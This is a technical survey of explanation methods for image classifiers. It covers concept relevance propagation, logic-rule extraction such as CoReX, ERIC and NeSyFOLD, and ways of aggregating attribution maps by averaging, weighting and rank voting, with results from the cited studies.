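The LRP variant is Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. An ordinary LRP map adds up the relevance that reaches the pixels through hundreds of filters. CRP separates these streams. One runs LRP from the class score down to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one filter, sets that of all the others to zero, and continues to the pixels:

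$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,\delta_k\,R_k$$

Here $\delta_k$ is 1 if neuron $k$ belongs to the chosen filter and 0 otherwise. Suppose a teapot's class score is 10, and three filters that respond to handles, spouts and flowers have relevance 6, 5 and −1. The map for the spout filter then sums to 5 and shows where the evidence for a spout is in the image. The three maps add up to the ordinary LRP map, so CRP conserves relevance as LRP does and only separates it by filter.

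To find out what a filter responds to, Achtibat and colleagues search a collection of images for the ones where the filter received the most relevance, and crop each one to the relevant region. They prefer relevance to activation because a filter can respond strongly to an image without influencing the output.

On a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary relevance map mainly highlighted the black eye and the red stripe on the head. The sorted relevance showed that filters for red spots and black eyes contributed, but the dotted texture of the plumage contributed most.

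### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a type of machine learning that produces a set of logical rules. It needs positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, which is a list of facts about each example. The rules should cover every positive example and no negative one. CoReX mainly uses an ILP program called Aleph. Four invented images show how Aleph works.

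| Image | The network's answer | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Teapot | Handle, spout, flowers, spout right of handle |
| B | Teapot | Handle, spout, lid, spout right of handle |
| C | Vase | Handle, flowers |
| D | Vase | Handle, spout, spout left of handle |

Aleph picks a positive example, say A, and writes the most specific rule that fits it, with all four facts as conditions. That rule covers only A, so Aleph searches for a more general one by dropping conditions. "Has a handle" covers all four images. "Has a spout" excludes C but still covers D. "The spout is right of the handle" covers A and B but neither vase, so Aleph keeps it, removes A and B from the list and continues with any remaining positive examples.

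The images are labelled with the network's predictions rather than their true classes because the rules are meant to describe the network. Strict coverage makes ILP sensitive to noise, so a single unusual image can force an odd rule. Finzel and colleagues consider this an advantage for explanation, since the odd rule makes the network's mistake visible.

### CoReX from image to rule

CoReX compares two similar classes and takes five steps:

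1. The network classifies the images, and its answers divide them into positive and negative examples.
2. CRP, with the LRP-ε rule, computes the relevance of each filter in the last convolutional layer. CoReX keeps the filters above a threshold, which it sets at a quantile of the relevance values in that dataset.
3. For each remaining filter, CoReX draws a polygon around the region where its relevance lies.
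4. It compares the polygons in pairs and writes the results as facts, such as "above", "left of", "overlaps", "contains" or "close to". Each fact also records whether the relevance was positive or negative.
5. Aleph learns rules from these facts.

For the teapots and vases, VGG-16 supplied 170 negative examples and 161 positive ones, including four vases that it had mistaken for teapots. Finzel and colleagues illustrate the output with the rule that an image shows a teapot if it contains a spout and a handle, both with positive relevance, and the spout is to the right of the handle. This covers only teapots that point to the right, so a full explanation needs several rules.

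The program's actual output is less readable because it identifies filters by number. Its broadest rule, "teapot, if concept 27 is above concept 311", covered 97 of the 161 positive examples. A person has to look at the reference images to replace the numbers with words such as "lid" or "handle".

### How CoReX performed in tests

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four tasks in which the classes share parts but may differ in how those parts are arranged. The Picasso dataset contains faces with eyes, nose and mouth in the right or the wrong places. Adience contains everyday photographs of faces labelled female or male. The third task used images of teapots and vases from ImageNet, and the fourth used PathMNIST, a set of tiny images of healthy and cancerous colon tissue. VGG-16 classified the images in the first three tasks, and ResNet-50 classified the tissue images.

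They measured how often the rules and the network gave the same answer. They also switched off filters in the network, first only those that never passed the relevance threshold, then those that appear in the rules as well. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

| Images | Agreement with the network | Filters in the rules | F1 without irrelevant filters | F1 without rule filters as well |
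|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 98.6% | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso, test | 99.8% | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Adience, training | 100% | 10 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Adience, test | 99.75% | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases | 99.7% | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tissue, training | 100% | 6 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Tissue, test | 99.8% | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The Adience rows use "female" as the target class.

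High agreement shows that Aleph can fit the network's answers, but not that its rules predict the answers for new images. Aleph learned one set of rules from the network's training images and another from its test images, and the researchers measured each set's agreement on the same images it was learned from. On the Picasso training images, the widest rule covered only 44 of 257 positive examples, which suggests that many of the rules were narrow.

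Masking is a stronger test because it changes the network itself. Masking the filters in the rules made performance collapse on the Picasso faces and fall a little on Adience. But the network still separated teapots from vases perfectly with all ten rule filters masked. Other filters may carry the same information, as with the face detector that needs only one of two eyes, or the network may never have depended on these ten. Finzel and colleagues read the results as strong but imperfect support for the rules. They compared only the two conditions in the table, so part of the drop on the faces might have come from losing any 31 or 44 relevant filters, rather than the specific ones in the rules.

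In the human evaluation, four people with experience in ornithology or birding ranked 64 explanations for a network that told similar sparrows and similar blackbirds apart. The explanations were of four kinds: a heatmap, a rule translated into a sentence, the two combined, and an official description of the species. They generally ranked the combination and the official description above the heatmap or the sentence alone.

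The experts agreed moderately on the sparrows, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on the blackbirds, with an alpha of 0.18. The combination also contains everything in the two explanations it beat. The official descriptions ranked high even though they contain no information about the network, so the ranking measures how well an explanation helps people distinguish birds rather than how faithfully it describes the network.

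### Other ways to extract rules

CoReX follows two earlier methods from the same group at the University of Bamberg. One of them, LIME-Aleph, replaces the linear surrogate in LIME with rules from Aleph. It explains one image at a time, and according to *HyDI* (2026), its first version relied on visual attributes that people defined in advance.

The later method, by Rabold and colleagues, explains a whole class. It is the combination of concept embedding and rule learning that Khan describes. They trained detectors for noses, mouths and eyes with 452 labelled images for each part. They then used Aleph to learn rules from the positions of the detected parts in 100 Picasso images. For VGG-16, the result was a single rule, roughly "an image shows a face if a nose is above a mouth and another part is above the nose". Over all 1,998 test images, the rules gave the same classification as three different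 networks in 99.05% to 99.75% of cases. Most of these images were not used to learn the rules, so this is better evidence of generalisation than CoReX's figures.

Rabold and colleagues obtained one short rule with readable names because they supplied three concepts and the masks to detect them. CoReX needs no labels in advance and can find parts that nobody thought of, but its explanation for the same kind of faces used dozens of numbered filters.

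A separate line of work converts filters directly into true-or-false statements, without using relevance. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, count a filter as active if the total strength of its feature map exceeds its average over the training images. A decision-tree program then learns which active and inactive filters go with each class. On photographs of desert roads, forest roads and streets, 25 rules reached 89.4% accuracy on the validation images, compared with 94.8% for VGG-16. Over ten such combinations of three classes, the rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network.

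After the researchers named the filters, one rule read "if there is a crowd and no grass, the image shows a street". No person would reason this way in general, but Townsend and colleagues argue that the inference is reasonable for a network trained only on images of streets, forests and desert roads, and that an explanation of a machine's reasoning need not resemble human reasoning. The rule also reproduced one of the network's mistakes, classifying a forest scene with people and no grass as a street.

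*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) uses a different learner, FOLD-SE-M, which produces general rules with exceptions. The paper also tests this learner after retraining the network with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on only a few filters. The table gives the rules' agreement with the network and, after the comma, their total number of conditions.

| Task | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD after retraining |
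|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom or bedroom | 97% | 89%, 52 | 93%, 28 | 93%, 12 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 65%, 171 | 67%, 131 | 70%, 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 39%, 208 | 46%, 131 | 49%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 626 | 75%, 418 | 85%, 99 |

NeSyFOLD's rules are much shorter than ERIC's and agree slightly better with the network. But agreement falls quickly as the number of classes grows, and with ten classes the rules disagree with the network more than half the time. CoReX avoided this problem by comparing only two classes at a time.

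### What a threshold throws away

Logic rules use facts that are true or false, but relevance is a number, so converting it into facts requires a threshold. If the threshold is 0.30, a teapot spout with relevance 0.31 becomes a fact and one with relevance 0.29 is dropped, although the two were almost equally relevant to the network's output. The rule learner then processes the second teapot as if it had no spout.

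This happened in the CoReX experiment, where the network recognised one teapot correctly but the rules rejected it because the spout was not among the most relevant concepts in that image. Finzel and colleagues point out that such disagreements help to identify unusual images, which is useful to someone checking the network's decisions, but the rules still explain this decision incorrectly. Setting the threshold at a quantile adapts it to each dataset, but the cutoff is still sharp. The threshold was also lenient across a whole dataset, since 498 of VGG-16's 512 filters appeared in the facts about teapots and vases.

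ERIC's accuracy dropped as Townsend and colleagues converted more layers into rules, and the number of conditions grew exponentially. Padalkar and colleagues likewise attribute the decline in accuracy with more classes to the conversion into ones and zeros, because more filters then have to carry useful information.

In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose training networks whose filters already behave almost like switches, so that applying a threshold discards little information. This changes the network to suit the explanation, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

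### Filters with several meanings and no names

CRP, CoReX and ERIC all treat each filter as one concept. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that the relationship between filters and concepts may be many-to-many. If one filter responds to both cabinets and doors, a rule that requires the filter to be active cannot show which of them the network detected. The assumption remains common. For example, *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a network that processes DNA sequences and counts every filter as one concept.

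Achtibat and colleagues partly address this. Because relevance depends on the class, one can collect a separate set of reference images for each class that uses a filter and compare the sets. This can reveal that a filter has two roles, but the rule learner still receives a single symbol for it.

When a filter responds to several kinds of object, NeSyFOLD can include more than one name in its label. It takes the ten images that activate the filter most, measures how much of the highlighted area each labelled object fills, and keeps every name whose score is within a set margin of the highest. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and a margin of 0.1, the filter is labelled "cabinets, doors". A wider margin makes it more likely that at least one name fits a given image, but makes the rule vaguer.

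*ConceptFlow* (2025) replaces each filter's single label with weights over several concepts, and traces how concepts in one layer give rise to concepts in the next. Many filters can also represent the same concept, so *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) groups filters with similar feature maps before learning the rules.

Naming also involves judgement. Achtibat and colleagues say that names such as "red spot" reflect their subjective reading of the reference images. Townsend and colleagues found some forest filters hard to tell apart and called one of them "TreesMisc". They argue that the rules work whatever the labels are, and that a network may have found a regularity that has no name yet. The labels don't affect the predictions, but a rule about "TreesMisc" explains little to a reader.

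Two recent methods assign labels automatically. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) links a neuron's activity to visual properties by using a program to search a knowledge base about the images for a logical description that fits one set of examples and excludes another. Rule learning therefore produces the label itself, but the label can only use properties in the knowledge base.

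*LLEXICORP* (2025) uses a language model to name the concepts that CRP finds and explain their role in the prediction. Its instructions let the language model name something that is not in the picture. For example, if a filter stands for sand and the image shows a camel on grass, the language model should answer "sand" because camels often appear on sand. The network may have learned that association, but the language model could also supply it from general knowledge when the network has not learned it.

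### The surrogate objection

Rules can match a network's answers without matching how it reaches them. For example, the two classes of Picasso faces differ only in the arrangement of the parts, and the networks that Rabold and colleagues explained classified them with more than 99% accuracy. Anyone who knew the task could write "the eyes are above the nose and the nose is above the mouth" without looking at the network, and that rule would agree with the network on nearly every image.

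CoReX's results show that agreement with a network is weak evidence that a set of rules explains its decisions. Finzel and colleagues repeated the teapot experiment with another ILP program, Popper, in two settings. One set of rules used 3 filters and the other 370, and both agreed with the network on every image. Aleph's rules used 10 filters and agreed on 99.7%. These three sets of rules cannot all be equally good accounts of what the network relied on. Finzel and colleagues stress that similar concepts, such as the handle, spout and lid, appeared in both programs' rules, which they take as a sign of robustness.

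In another trial, a rule about faces depended on an artefact at the border of the image. When the researchers barred the program from using the artefact, the new rules covered all the same examples except the one odd image. This is convenient for a user who wants sensible rules, but it also means that a user can remove a concept from the explanation while the network still uses it.

One rule from the tissue experiment classified tissue as cancerous if concept 1097 was at the bottom right of concept 247. But ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all positions after its last convolutional layer, so its final step cannot use where one filter responds relative to another. The relation may still describe the images accurately, and earlier layers may use similar relations to build their features.

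Rabold and colleagues concede that their chosen concepts may not be the features the network uses. They suggest starting with a much larger pool of concepts, since ILP is good at discarding irrelevant ones, and looking for the smallest set that contains the information behind the decision. A larger pool would be less likely to omit a concept the network uses, but a learner can still select one that merely occurs alongside it.

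Another answer is to let the rules make the decision. NeSyFOLD replaces all layers after the last convolutional layer with its rules, so the rules exactly describe the new model's final step. *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025) similarly places a decision tree on top of convolutional layers and limits how many features each branch may use. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) extends the approach to vision transformers. These have no filters that already act as part detectors, so the method adds a layer of nearly binary concepts.

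*HyDI* keeps the neural network and combines it with learned rules in one ensemble. When a rule predicts a class, that rule directly explains the prediction, and the network plays no part. In all these designs, the explanation is faithful because the model has changed, so it does not explain the original network. Where the rules use convolutional features, those features still need to be explained.

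Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) use no surrogate in *Towards Symbolic XAI*. They divide the network's output into the effects of single inputs and of inputs acting together, then give a logical formula a relevance score by adding up the effects of all the sets of inputs for which it is true. In the study-room classifier, the book contributes 3 alone and another 2 together with the desk and lamp, so "book and not lamp" scores 3, "book and lamp" scores 2, and "book" scores 5, the same as its occlusion score. Schnake and colleagues show that occlusion and SHAP are both special cases of the framework.

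In one example, a network classified the emotion on a face. An ordinary relevance map gave the mouth a high score. The logic formulas also showed that the mouth without the eyes contributed more than the mouth and eyes together, so the network hardly combined the two.

These scores come from the network's own output rather than from a model trained to imitate it. However, like exact Shapley values, the method is practical only for a small number of regions or words. Its formulas also cover only whether inputs are present or absent. They can express that a teapot needs both a handle and a spout, but not that the spout must be on the right.

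## Averaging and voting over finished maps

Attribution methods often give different explanations for the same prediction, and their users have no agreed way to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their job. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. In a separate survey, 14 people who met such conflicts at work were asked how they resolved them. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method. Five had no answer, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

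On images, how much the methods disagree depends on whether they score regions or individual pixels. For photographs classified by ResNet-18, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image regions almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, ranked individual pixels with a correlation of 0.001. The correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP is high partly because of the set-up. Both fit a linear model to partly hidden versions of the image, and both used the same regions, the outlines of labelled objects. A photograph usually has only a few such regions.

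Averaging the maps, or taking a vote across them, avoids having to choose one. Both approaches work with any methods that score the same pixels or patches, so they can include occlusion, SHAP, LRP and deconvolution, but not inversion or logic rules.

### Bringing the maps to one scale

The raw values of two methods can differ by orders of magnitude. In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) averaged seven maps without adjusting them, and the map with the largest values dominated the average. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 24 of whom thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable.

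Normalisation puts the maps on a common scale, but some versions also change what the maps mean. The table shows five versions applied to the LRP map used earlier, which has scores of 3, −1, 1 and 1.

| Normalisation | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | 0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Keeps signs and ratios |
| Divide by the sum of absolute values | 0.50, −0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | Keeps signs and ratios |
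| Stretch to the range from 0 to 1 | 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | Evidence against the class becomes zero |
| Take absolute values, divide by the largest | 1, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Evidence against the class looks like evidence for it |
| Z-score: subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 1.41, −1.41, 0, 0 | Weak evidence for the class becomes zero |

If two maps conserve the same output difference, dividing each by its sum only changes the unit. But it inflates the scores when positive and negative ones nearly cancel. For example, 3 and −2.9 become 30 and −29. The z-score is numerically safer, but it makes every map sum to zero, so the map no longer conserves the output difference.

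In *NormEnsembleXAI*, Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) warn that subtracting the mean or the median can reverse the sign of a score, and that scores of equal size but opposite sign cancel in an average. A pixel with 3 in one map and −3 in the other then looks the same as a pixel that both methods ignore, so the average hides a serious disagreement.

The best way to normalize the maps depends on the test. In Mahlau and Nolde's insertion and deletion tests, rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 gave the best insertion score, dividing by a measure of the map's overall size gave the best deletion score, and the z-score came close to the best on both. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues found that a median-based version of the z-score produced averages about three times as sensitive to small changes in the image as the standard z-score did.

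### Plain and variance-weighted averages

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, proposed two ways to combine normalised maps. The plain average of $J$ maps is

$$\bar E = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} E_j$$

The variance-weighted version divides this average, pixel by pixel, by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $J$ scores plus a constant $\varepsilon$:

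$$E_{\text{var}} = \frac{\bar E}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Suppose three methods give one pixel the scores 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and another pixel 0.9, 0 and 0. Both pixels average 0.3, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.42 for the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives the first pixel a score of 3 and the second about 0.57. It treats disagreement as a sign of error, which is plausible if the 0.9 is a false positive, but harmful if the method that gave it is the only one that detects some kind of evidence.

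Rieger and Hansen set $\varepsilon$ to ten times the average standard deviation in the dataset, so average disagreement among the methods lowered a pixel's score by only about 9% compared with full agreement.

Mahlau and Nolde tried a more direct correction, which subtracts part of the standard deviation from the average. They borrowed it from Bayesian optimisation, a technique for deciding where to sample next when each experiment takes a lot of time or money. Its acquisition functions are formulas that combine the expected value of a point with the uncertainty about that value. They applied these formulas once to every pixel and, despite the name, did not search for the best weights.

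### What the error formula guarantees

Rieger and Hansen support averaging with a short proof. They assume that a true map $\hat E$ exists for each image and measure a method's error as its squared distance from that map. One can split the difference between the true map and any component into two steps:

$$\hat E - E_j = (\hat E - \bar E) + (\bar E - E_j)$$

Squaring the right-hand side produces the squares of the two brackets and a mixed term, $2(\hat E - \bar E)\cdot(\bar E - E_j)$. The mixed term disappears when one averages over all methods, because the deviations from an average add up to zero. What remains is

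$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\hat E - E_j\|^2 = \|\hat E - \bar E\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\bar E - E_j\|^2$$

The left side is the mean error of the components. The right side is the error of the average map plus the spread of the components around it. The spread is never negative, so the average map's error can't be larger than the components' mean error.

The following cases show what this means for a single pixel whose true score is 10.

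| Scores from two methods | Their squared errors | Typical error | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 4 and 16 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 and 14 | 0 and 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 14 and 16 | 16 and 36 | 26 | 25 |

Suppose the correct score is 10. If two methods give 8 and 14, they err in opposite directions, and their average is more accurate than either. If they give 10 and 14, the average is better than the typical method but worse than the one that was right. If they give 14 and 16, both err in the same direction, and averaging hardly helps. Averaging is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as the typical method, but not as well as the best one.

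A more basic weakness is the assumption that a true map exists. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values both satisfy the three principles of fair division but divide some joint effects differently, so it's unclear which of them $\hat E$ should match. The proof also holds for any choice of $\hat E$. Even if $\hat E$ were a photograph of an unrelated object, the average would be no further from it than the typical component is. The formula therefore doesn't show that an average describes the network, and evidence for that has to come from experiments.

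Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, prove a similar bound for the distance itself instead of its square. They conclude that averaging does better than using one method alone, which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. They also show that averaging can make a map harder to read. If one map scores two pixels −1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1, each map is as simple as possible because it uses only one pixel. Their average is −0.5 and 0.5, which is as complex as a two-pixel map can be.

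One method searches the space between the component maps for a simpler map. On one image of a handwritten 4, the simplest component map had a complexity (measured as entropy) of 3.69, compared with 3.21 for the best map the search found. This kind of search favours maps that concentrate on few pixels, whether or not the network used only those pixels.

Bhatt and colleagues also average over inputs instead of methods. They explain a case by averaging the Shapley values of its nearest neighbours in the training data, with more weight on closer neighbours. On three tabular datasets, this lowered the average sensitivity of the explanations to small changes, for example from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data. The method suits tables because each column means the same thing in every row. It is less suited to photographs, where the same pixel position may show an ear in one image and grass in another.

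### How averages compare with their components

Rieger and Hansen tested five networks on ImageNet. They averaged the gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and used only the positive scores. To measure quality, they removed image segments in order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's output fell, with a higher score being better.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Variance-weighted average |
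|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 (guided backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

Rieger and Hansen state that the averages beat every individual method on every network, but on ResNet50 the plain average only tied with guided backpropagation at 80.9, and the variance-weighted average led both by 0.1. The variance-weighted average was never more than half a point better than the plain one, as expected from its mild correction.

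With averaging, nobody has to know in advance which method suits which network. Guided backpropagation was the best component on ResNet50 but the worst of the five on Inception, where it scored 73.7. On small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the averages performed about as well as the best components. Rieger and Hansen suggest that simpler tasks leave less uncertainty for averaging to remove. They also found that averaging made the maps harder to manipulate.

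Other experiments found smaller or less consistent gains. Mahlau and Nolde explained a ResNet-18's predictions on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The plain average of their seven maps had a better insertion score than any single map, but three of the single maps did better on deletion. Subtracting half a standard deviation from this average raised the insertion score from 0.3808 to 0.3896. They had tuned the factor of one half on ImageNet. Reusing it on a set of traffic signs, which is a fairer test, raised the score from 0.6740 to 0.6798.

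More elaborate acquisition functions performed worse than the plain average. The weakest scored 0.2646 on insertion because it concentrated on a few pixels and left the others unranked.

Weak maps also lowered the ensemble's score. Mahlau and Nolde added maps one at a time, from best to worst on insertion, and the score fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh. On deletion, an ensemble of two maps did best. The researchers still recommend using all available maps, because the losses were small and finding the best subset takes work.

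Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues combined twelve methods, including occlusion, deconvolution and sampled Shapley values, for a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table compares the mean score of the twelve methods with the scores of two combinations. The plain average is taken over the maps' z-scores. The trained combination uses human-drawn outlines to learn to predict an object's outline from the twelve maps.

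| Measure | Better | Mean of components | Plain average | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, a deletion test | Lower | 0.051 | 0.023 | 0.102 |
| Similarity of maps for different classes | Lower | 0.367 | 0.107 | 0.735 |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Lower | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.227 |
| Sparseness | Higher | 0.553 | 0.462 | 0.395 |
| Highest score falls on the object | Higher | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

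The plain average beat the mean of its components on every measure except sparseness. But on each measure, at least one of the twelve methods beat all the ensembles, and it was a different method each time. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues therefore see the main benefit of averaging as acceptable performance on all measures at once.

The trained combination was the best at finding the object and by far the least faithful. It learned to put high scores in the middle of the picture and near-zero scores at the edges, which helps find the object because photographers often center their subjects, but has nothing to do with the network. Another variant weighted each method by how stable its maps were under noise and how consistent they were between different networks. It scored about as well as the plain average but took 49 seconds per explanation, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the average,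 not counting the time to compute the component maps.

### Weights optimised for each image

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights separately for each image, looking for the weighted average that does best on a given measure of quality. One such measure is infidelity. To compute it, one blurs a random fifth of the image and compares the sum of the blurred pixels' scores with the fall in the class score. Infidelity is the average squared difference over many random regions, so lower is better.

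Suppose that two maps predict the effect of blurring two regions. Map A overestimates the first effect by 2 and underestimates the second by 1. Map B underestimates the first by 1 and overestimates the second by 1. The infidelity is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 for A and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for B. Averaging the maps equally reduces the errors to 0.5 and 0, and the infidelity to 0.125. The best weights, 5/13 for A and 8/13 for B, reduce the infidelity to 0.04. If both maps instead overestimate both effects, A by 2 and 1 and B by 1 and 1, the best weights are 0 for A and 1 for B.

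For $k$ methods, let $\Gamma$ be a table of these errors, with one row per region and one column per method. The weights $\omega$ solve

$$\min_{\omega}\ \omega^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Gamma^{\top}\Gamma\big]\,\omega \qquad \text{with } \omega_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

This is a quadratic program because the objective contains only squares and products of the weights, and the conditions are linear. Standard software finds its global minimum quickly. One can also optimise several measures together by adding their matrices.

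The guarantee is stronger than for a plain average. The allowed weights include 1 for a single method and 0 for the rest, so the exact optimum is never worse than the best component on the chosen measure. The program uses only a sample of regions, so its weights are estimates. Decker and colleagues prove that the expected loss from this estimation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ samples, with high probability. However, the constant in the bound grows with the number of pixels in a region, which is about 10,000 for a fifth of a 224 × 224 image. The bound is therefore very loose for photographs, and the measured results are better evidence.

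Those results come from 500 ImageNet images per network. Decker and colleagues used 50 samples to set the weights and 200 new ones to evaluate them. The seven components were Grad-CAM, two of its variants, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. The table gives the infidelity.

| Map | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) |
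| Plain average | 2.928 | 2.661 | 0.479 |
| Weights optimised for stability | 2.956 | 2.678 | 0.483 |
| Weights optimised for both | 2.729 | 2.514 | 0.467 |
| Weights optimised for infidelity | 2.595 | 2.390 | 0.443 |

The plain average was slightly worse than the best single method on all three networks. Optimised weights lowered the infidelity on ResNet18 by 11% compared with SmoothGrad. Weights optimised for stability gave slightly worse infidelity than plain averaging, so improving one property can worsen another.

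The optimised map would be expected to improve on the measure used to set its weights, so Decker and colleagues tried other tests on ResNet18 with gradient-based components. When they replaced the regions with black or the image's average colour instead of blurring them, the optimised map still had the lowest infidelity, about 2.8 compared with 3.1 for the best component.

The results differed in a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels first. The class score fell by an average of 9.50 with the map optimised for infidelity, 9.77 with guided backpropagation and 9.84 with VarGrad, which maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The map optimised for stability did best, with a fall of 10.37. A map can therefore predict the effect of blurring random regions well without ranking the most important pixels highest.

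Mixing different families of methods helped a little in a smaller experiment with 100 images. The optimised infidelity was 2.82 for three gradient-based methods, 2.92 for three methods that hide parts of the image (LIME, Shapley values and feature ablation), and 2.76 for all six. Such a weighted average can still miscount joint effects, as the average of Shapley values and occlusion did in the study-room example.

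The method can also combine several versions of one explanation method, each with different settings. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME and found that, for small objects, the program gave more weight to the versions that select few regions. The user therefore doesn't have to choose the number of regions in advance.

### Stability and guided backpropagation

To measure stability, Decker and colleagues add slight noise to the image and record how much the map changes, so lower values in the table mean greater stability. Guided backpropagation was the most stable component on three of the four convolutional networks tested.

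| Map | VGG16 | AlexNet | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.515 | 0.430 | 0.483 | 0.832 |
| VarGrad | 0.599 | 0.571 | 0.553 | 0.747 |
| Plain average of seven methods | 0.596 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.586 |
| Weights optimised for stability | 0.424 | 0.349 | 0.410 | 0.505 |

This stability is less valuable than it seems, because guided backpropagation largely recovers the image, and a little noise barely changes how an image looks. If one of the components were a fixed picture, identical for every input and every network, its sensitivity would be zero. A program that minimises sensitivity alone would give that picture all the weight, and the resulting explanation would be perfectly stable but contain no information about the input or the network.

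The paper presents the weights as box plots and does not state an average for guided backpropagation. Decker and colleagues report that most methods' weights ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across images, and that the methods with the higher weights differed between networks.

Another experiment gives indirect evidence of guided backpropagation's weight. On 100 images and ResNet18, the sensitivity was 0.52 with DeepLIFT and VarGrad. Adding guided backpropagation lowered it to 0.43, and adding four more methods lowered it only to 0.41. Most of the improvement therefore came from guided backpropagation. Later additions usually help less whatever they are, so this result doesn't establish its weight, but the weight is probably not small.

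Minimising infidelity as well guards against the empty explanation, because a fixed picture predicts the network's output badly. Decker and colleagues recommend this combined objective as the default. Anyone who includes guided backpropagation should still publish the weights, since readers can't otherwise tell how much of the map is a copy of the photograph.

Setting the weights for stability took 22.6 seconds per image on VGG16, compared with 0.8 seconds for infidelity, because every method has to explain every noisy copy.

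### Voting on ranked patches

Voting rules avoid the problem of scale by using only the order of the scores. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, compare four of them. They divide each image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, average the absolute scores in each patch and rank the patches. Because the scores are absolute, a patch with strong evidence against the class ranks as high as one with strong evidence for it. The rankings come from ten methods: the gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, feature ablation, GradientSHAP and a version of Deep SHAP.

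The four rules combine the rankings as follows:

- *Borda count*: each patch receives points according to its position in each ranking, and the points are added up.
- *Reciprocal rank fusion*: each ranking gives a patch $1/(c + r)$ points, where $r$ is its rank and $c$ a constant, so the top positions count for more.
- *Kemeny–Young*: the result is the order that contradicts the rankings on the fewest pairs of patches. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this is the counterpart of an average for rankings.
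- *Schulze method*: patches compete in pairs, and the strongest chains of majorities determine the order.

The rules can produce different winners. Suppose two methods rank four patches A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. The Borda count assigns 3, 2, 1 and 0 points by rank, so B wins with 7 points to A's 6. Kemeny–Young and Schulze put A first, because two of the three methods prefer A to every other patch. One strongly dissenting method can therefore change the winner under the Borda count.

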